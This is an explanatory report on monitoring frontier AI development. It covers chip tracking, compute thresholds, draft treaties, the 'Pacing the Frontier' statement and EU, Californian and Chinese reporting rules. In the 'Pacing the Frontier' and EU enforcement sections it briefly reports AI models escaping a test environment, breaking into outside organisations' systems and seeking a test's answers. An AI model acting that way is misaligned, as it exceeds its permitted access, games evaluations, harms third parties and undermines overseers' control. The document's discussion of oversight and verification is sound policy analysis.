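# Monitoring the building of advanced AI: what it could cover and how monitoring has worked for other dual-use technologies

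## What does it mean to monitor the building of AI systems?

Monitoring the building of AI systems means regularly collecting information about who owns the chips, what runs in the data centres, which models are in training and what the finished models can do. Proposals differ on whether national governments or an international body should do this work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear work stays civilian. Most proposals cover frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and exclude the far larger number of small systems that universities, firms and hobbyists train.

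### How developers build a frontier model

The work starts with hardware. A developer buys or rents AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and needs large numbers of them close together. A data centre supplies the chips with power and cooling and links them tightly enough that thousands can share one calculation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, treats those fast links as the feature that separates AI chips from the graphics cards in gaming computers. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

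The model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the finished weights can run it. The weights start close to random. During the training run, the long computation that produces a model from data, the chips pass text and other material through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this step thousands or millions of times. Shavit described runs that occupied hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the largest runs have grown well beyond that since 2023.

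Compute means computing power, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. People quote compute both as a rate (FLOP per second, how fast a chip works) and as a total (FLOP, how much arithmetic a whole training run took). If a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, 20,000 of them running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Real runs fall well short of full speed because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total would be about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Some rules apply only above a set total, known as a compute threshold.

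Post-training follows the first large training run and shapes or strengthens the model, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or refuse certain requests. The developer evaluates what the model can do and how it behaves, and may then release it as an online service or by publishing the weights. Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. These stages overlap, because developers also test models during training and their own staff often use a model long before any customer does.

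Inference can run on the same chips as training, which makes the two harder to tell apart from outside. A finished model is a file, and Shavit pointed out that once the weights exist, people can copy them without being detected. He therefore concentrates on the earlier stage, when the project still occupies a large building full of traceable equipment.

### Monitoring, verification, licensing and evaluation

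Writers on the subject use these four words loosely, and a good deal of argument turns on which of them a proposal really involves.

Monitoring is the regular collection of information about an activity, whether or not a rule limits it. For example, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The government would then know who was training what, even if it had no power to object.

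Verification means checking whether a party is following a stated rule or has made a true declaration, so it needs a definite claim to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo gives the example of a claim that a particular set of chips is running only inference, not training. (Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in demand for it.) Inspectors could confirm this claim without learning anything about how capable the model is.

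Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it acts, and the authority can refuse. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants.

Model evaluation examines the finished model. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would develop risk benchmarks and test new models before their broad release (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Such a body could learn a lot about a model without knowing where the developer trained it or on how many chips, but it would learn nothing about models that developers didn't submit.

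A single scheme can combine several of these. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one in which the developer gives notice, the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access, and governments could later require a licence. The board classes all of this as "verification", which it defines broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

Every such scheme also has to deal with both declared activity, which a party has reported to the inspecting body, and undeclared activity, which it has not. Suppose a company declares 50,000 chips but owns 60,000. Inspectors could confirm that the company is using all 50,000 as it said and still miss a forbidden training run on the other 10,000. Part of Shavit's proposal addresses this problem by having the countries that produce chips account for each one, so that nobody could build up a secret stock and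 under-report the total. He concedes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them.

### Why a dual-use technology invites monitoring

States can ban a weapon outright, as many have done with land mines and cluster munitions. Under such a ban, having a stock of mines is itself a breach, and the owner's purpose hardly matters. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes these bans from non-proliferation regimes, which aim to keep states from acquiring the technology behind a weapon (CNAS, 2022).

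AI fits neither pattern easily because it is a dual-use technology, with both peaceful and harmful uses, and few governments would give up the peaceful ones. Shavit compares it with uranium. The same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator arranges them and how long they run. Finding a centrifuge therefore proves little about its purpose, and someone has to keep monitoring how its owner uses it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 gave that task to the IAEA. Shavit credits this arrangement with helping to hold the number of nuclear-armed states to nine while 33 countries have nuclear power, though those figures alone don't show how much of the restraint came from inspection.

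With AI, harmless and harmful uses look even more alike. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. This similarity makes monitoring necessary, but it also means that inspectors must look further inside the operation to tell the two apart. Doing so could expose trade secrets, customers' data and military work, which a data centre may hold side by side.

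### Early history of the idea

People were discussing AI arms control well before frontier data centres existed. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addresses a dispute about a hypothetical "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors at ever greater speed. Several authors wanted regulation to slow progress towards it. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. The paper focuses on how the AI case differs from the nuclear one.

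Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, since an accident during development could harm everyone and a small lead might bring military dominance. But they thought an agreement would be harder to reach and to police. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research, as they saw it, needed only skilled people and computers. Verification would therefore require "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout every member state. They also argued that a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful for later sanctions to work.

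In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. The proposals included review boards for risky research, like those that oversee medical studies; a treaty under which a body of experts could trigger national restrictions; and international mass surveillance. One idea was to use AI systems as inspectors that would have unlimited access to a site but could report only treaty violations, which would protect state secrets. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that the public would accept mass surveillance for the sake of AGI risk alone, and they reported the objection that nobody could say where ordinary AI ended and dangerous AGI began. They were still "generally supportive of regulation" because they considered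 an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not claim to know which form of regulation would work best.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued in their survey that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which even modest surveillance might detect. They were responding to several authors who had argued that AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. By 2023 the largest models clearly did need major investment, and Shavit based his proposal on this. He proposed that inspectors check records from specialised data-centre chips and leave personal computers alone, whereas Shulman and Armstrong had imagined watching scientists and computers everywhere. The aim was to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of these chips for a training run that broke agreed rules.

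Shavit acknowledges that the narrower target limits his framework. It works only as long as the most advanced models depend on large training runs and specialised chips, and it cannot cover harmful models trained on a small scale. He also presents it as an outline with unsolved technical problems, some of which may have no solution.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and its critics

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement signed by many employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. It says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and political means of controlling how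 fast automated AI research advances.

The statement's signers want the means of slowing down to exist before anyone has to decide whether to use them. The statement does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Monitoring matters here because a slowdown that nobody can check is hard to trust. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

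The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The signers' seniority is more striking than their number. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. A tally in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* compared the signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and estimated that 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure also counts signers from other parts of Google.

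The signers also disagree about what should follow. In published comments quoted by The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google says deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines would rather see the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

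The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed shortly before, in which two of its models broke out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a regime that examined only products being prepared for release would have had no reason to examine it.

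Opponents think AI arms control would weaken the side that took it seriously. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect American companies to obey any agreement because US courts and agencies would enforce it, but they expect China's leadership to make sure that Chinese companies don't comply. They argue that China is behind in several critical areas and that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up" would work to its advantage. They advise Washington to deny the technology to adversaries and to move quickly. "Going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to stay ahead, they write.

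Their argument is against an agreement that limits AI, and it is somewhat weaker against monitoring alone. A developer required to report large training runs would have to do some paperwork and give up some secrecy, but reporting would not in itself slow the work much. Denying chips to adversaries also requires someone to track where the chips go.

The deeper disagreement is about whether inspection can prevent cheating. Shavit assumes that an inspected party would willingly break the rules, but only if it could still appear compliant, so good enough inspection would keep it honest. Dodge and Hochberg argue that effective verification is impossible because AI models are proprietary. They also doubt that detecting violations would be enough, since the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to act.

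## Which parts of the process could be monitored?

Cheating would be harder at the stages outsiders can see, and the stages differ greatly in how visible they are. A handful of firms make the chips, and satellite photographs show the largest data centres, but a new training method may exist only in a few pages of code. A monitoring scheme need not cover every stage, however. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that strict governance of even one part of the chain can be useful.

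### Chip factories and their suppliers

The chain is narrowest at its start. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the logic to its memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce the high-bandwidth memory itself. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the commonest type of AI chip.)

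Inspectors at these plants could record each AI chip as it leaves the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to the building where its owner installs it. They would learn how much new compute enters the world and who receives it first. They could also check chip counts against memory and packaging output, because every frontier AI chip needs both. If the packaging lines handled more units than the chip maker declared, at least one of the two counts would be wrong.

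Factory records would not cover chips sold before monitoring began, or show what owners do with their chips. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect this protection to weaken if dangerous models come to need fewer or simpler chips.

### Chip owners and data centres

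Records become less complete once the chips are on the market. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, showing that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown holders, and some of these chips may have been smuggled. A government that could demand sales records could probably trace more of the chips than researchers working from public sources.

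Even rough totals of AI compute matter for negotiations because they indicate what each side could build. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow and that improvements in distributed training will let many separate sites act as one. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This would need little new technology but a lot of access. Alternatively, a chip could report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. This would mean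 fewer visits for the owner, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its location.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre while it is under construction. Epoch's researchers find candidate sites through public sources, then confirm the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the main visual clue. The power supply gives a rough ceiling on the number of chips, since 10 megawatts supports about as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The sites Epoch has located hold only 15 per cent of frontier chips, although it was looking only for large sites. Photographs don't show who rents the chips or what they are computing. Smaller sites, where a project might be hidden, look much like other commercial buildings.

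### Training runs and compute thresholds

A large training run can be recognised partly by its heavy network traffic, which results from its need for fast links between clusters of chips. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests that inspectors could use sample workloads from a data centre to learn which patterns of power draw and traffic go with innocuous use. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.) Firms that rent out chips are even better placed to recognise large runs. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, they largely have the non-confidential information needed to tell whether a customer is doing large-scale training or inference, and how much compute the job uses.

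Providers would not learn the purpose of the run from this information, and a customer who split a run between several providers might look small to each of them. The public knows even less. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that AI companies know how much compute they used to train each leading model and could publish the figures immediately.

Whether a run crosses a compute threshold depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they work and for how long. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 per second, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^19 over the 86,400 seconds in a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

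10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or 29,000 chips for 100 days. With 100,000 chips, the developer could finish in 29 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as much: 2,900 chips for 100 days.

There is also a rule of thumb that starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts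 in the calculation.

The two methods rely on different records, so an inspector could compare the chip logs with the declared size of the model and its data. A developer can also do both calculations before training starts. This is a large part of the appeal of compute thresholds, because no one can test a model's abilities before it exists.

### The numbers in the treaty proposals

Laws in the European Union and California already use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. Several draft treaties go further and would ban training above a set amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give figures. The lowest figures are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The other three proposals with figures are *Toward a Global Regime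 for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The H100 column shows the result of the arithmetic above for each ban.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Computing speed banned above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
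| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 290 | 10^22 | none given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2,900 | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 290,000 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 290,000 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The highest compute limit among these bans is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear and because algorithms will probably improve before any treaty takes effect. They note that some models close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), were only slightly above their limit. They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, but could reach 10^22, the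 threshold for monitoring, in 18 days.

A limit on a cluster's speed can constrain developers long before a limit on total computation does. The largest cluster permitted under *A Narrow Path* would have the peak speed of 10,000 H100s and would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A developer who wanted to reach that total sooner would have to link several clusters, so inspectors would need to check for such links.

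Lower thresholds cover many more organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips needed to reach the lowest threshold for a ban in 100 days would cost some $9 million, compared with $9 billion for the highest. Koopmanschap and Barten find that chip tracking and the supervision of known sites still work as the threshold falls, at a rising cost, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Finding undeclared sites becomes much harder.

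### Post-training and heavy use of finished models

After pretraining, the first large training run, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. Producing these attempts is a form of inference, so an observer who saw only power draw and network traffic might find them hard to distinguish from ordinary use of the model.

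The gains from post-training can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, was about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. A rule based only on pretraining would treat the two models alike. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any modification, whatever its size, that increased a model's capabilities.

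Inference is another gap. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter in use. If a company ran 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters for a month, each writing 50 tokens per second, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is well under 1 per cent of 10^26, and no training would have taken place. The copies might be writing customers' emails or designing a successor model. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover both inference and post-training. They note that monitoring inference requires knowing about every running copy, and they find it promising to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, then watch that data centre closely.

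### Research staff and use inside the company

Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips, and they leave few physical traces. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Staff can explain what a project is for, which satellite images can't show, but this approach depends on someone knowing about a breach and being willing to report it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which five include whistleblower protections and two would monitor where researchers are employed.

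Research does leave a trace in the compute that it uses, because people have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model to describe this:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If the model is right, halving research compute while labour stays the same would slow progress by about 27 per cent. The exponents are one modeller's assumption, though Tadepalli says the broad conclusion doesn't depend on them.

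Outsiders probably find the use of AI inside the company the hardest stage to see, but there is now one detailed attempt to examine it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* how METR's researchers reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that the company would also have expanded its compute for experiments.

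The estimate of a doubled pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Although Anthropic had agreed to the study, METR did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

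### Can a compute threshold keep up?

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. Post-training and inference weaken this link, and algorithmic progress weakens it further every year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves annually, a ban set at 10^25 FLOP would, after three years, permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty was signed.

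Recent figures suggest that progress is fast and uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. By its measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so these figures don't measure the effect of better algorithms alone.

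The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so that two years of ordinary research produced results at once. If so, the recent rate may not last. A sudden jump like this would still be a problem for a treaty, because a threshold that officials lowered on a steady schedule could then be far too high.

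Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can revise them, and Scher and colleagues' draft allows for this. Governments can also combine compute with other triggers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian bill from December 2026 that would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have also spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. Requiring both conditions spares smaller firms, but to cover a dangerous model that took little compute, a law would need a trigger that doesn't depend on compute.

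Pretraining loss could also be monitored. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the equivalent data for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. He regards loss as an excellent research tool, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into that kind of training.

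Tests of what a model can do are a more direct guide to its danger than compute is. But they come late in the process, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding early which projects to examine closely than for judging how dangerous a particular model is.

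### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A proposal from November 2026 would track how a company divides all its compute, instead of measuring one training run at a time. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for AI companies to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research and development, to safety research and to serving customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals and favours slowing AI development.

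*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company would log every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and who ran it. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capabilities work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An auditor would verify the disclosure.

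In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. A further 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds back into training. Non-capabilities research and safeguards against misuse take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle. A company that wanted to slow down could move compute from capabilities research to serving customers, and the next disclosures would show it. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail.

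Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on such disclosures. A company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody was watching. If a rule barred companies from using their newest models for research, auditors would have to account for every internal job to confirm that none was running a restricted model. The same problem arises with rules that require particular safeguards or approval before large training runs. He adds that delaying only training runs would let better algorithms pile up unused. The company might then advance in a sudden burst once it got approval, or a rival might steal the algorithms first. A limit on research compute would also slow the development of algorithms.

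Critics doubt that the categories would be reliable. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that limits on inputs such as compute "seem fairly easy to game", and would combine them with safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather restrict companies' internal use of new models than make them reallocate compute. Replying to him in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that compute caps are about as good as his approach or slightly better, and think that combining the two would be best if it were politically feasible.

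Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, and that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, but that is still large relative to a 15 per cent cap. If the error were six percentage points, a company reporting 15 per cent could really be using 21 per cent. Auditors would also have to establish that the company was not using chips missing from its records, which would require reliable information on who owns and rents the world's AI chips.

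## What must developers already report?

Among the main AI laws in force in December 2026, only the European Union's requires developers to tell a regulator about a large training run before the model is finished. California's law focuses on releases and accidents, and China's on services offered to the public. The US federal government dropped a mandatory reporting scheme in January 2025 and now relies on voluntary arrangements.

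| Rule | Status | Trigger | When the developer reports | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | AI Office of the European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Training above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require annual revenue over $500 million | At release; every three months on internal use; within 15 days of an incident | The public; state Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
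| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | At release; within 72 hours of an incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, generative AI measures | In force | A public service able to sway public opinion | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service; penalties under other laws |
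| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Quarterly, including plans for the next six months (proposed) | Department of Commerce | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Models that officials judge to be state of the art and a security risk | Up to 30 days before release | Several federal officials | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signing the accord | No fixed date | Outside auditor; committee of the company's board | None |
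| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for richer developers | At release; every three months on internal use; within 72 hours of an incident | Department of Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know the total before training ends because they reserve compute for large runs in advance.

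That second condition matters a great deal on a modern cluster. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If a developer counted the two weeks from that point and reported on the last day, it would already have performed almost 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reporting when it reserved the chips would give notice before training began.

The notice must include the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission discovers an unreported large model, it can place the model in the systemic-risk category itself.

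The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list documents that developers must submit later. These are reports of serious incidents and, for companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, safety frameworks and model reports. A model report is due by the time the model goes on the market.

### What the AI Office can demand

Until August 2026, companies could decline the Commission's requests for cooperation. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the AI Office would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began (both reported in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

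Those powers took effect on 2 August. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets it demand access to the model, including the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. That access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. Evaluators may require the company to switch off logging so that it can't see what they test.

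If independent experts carry out an evaluation, the Commission chooses them. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a developer that supplies incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. For a company with annual turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. This gives developers a strong reason to answer truthfully, as long as the AI Office can detect false answers.

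Its capacity to do so is limited. The office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

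### The first requests, and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The office asked about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

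By October the office was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's accidents. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a summary of Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

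Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December. Four months after its powers began, the AI Office had asked three rounds of questions and was still assessing the answers. The slow start is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

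Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these accidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the two OpenAI models involved was such a prototype. If that exception applies, the EU's power to examine a model would be weakest while the developer is still building it.

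Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but doesn't require an outside audit.

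SB 53 doesn't require developers to report that a training run has started. It does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about an unreleased model that only the company's staff use, but how much it learns depends on what the company assessed and chose to put in the summary.

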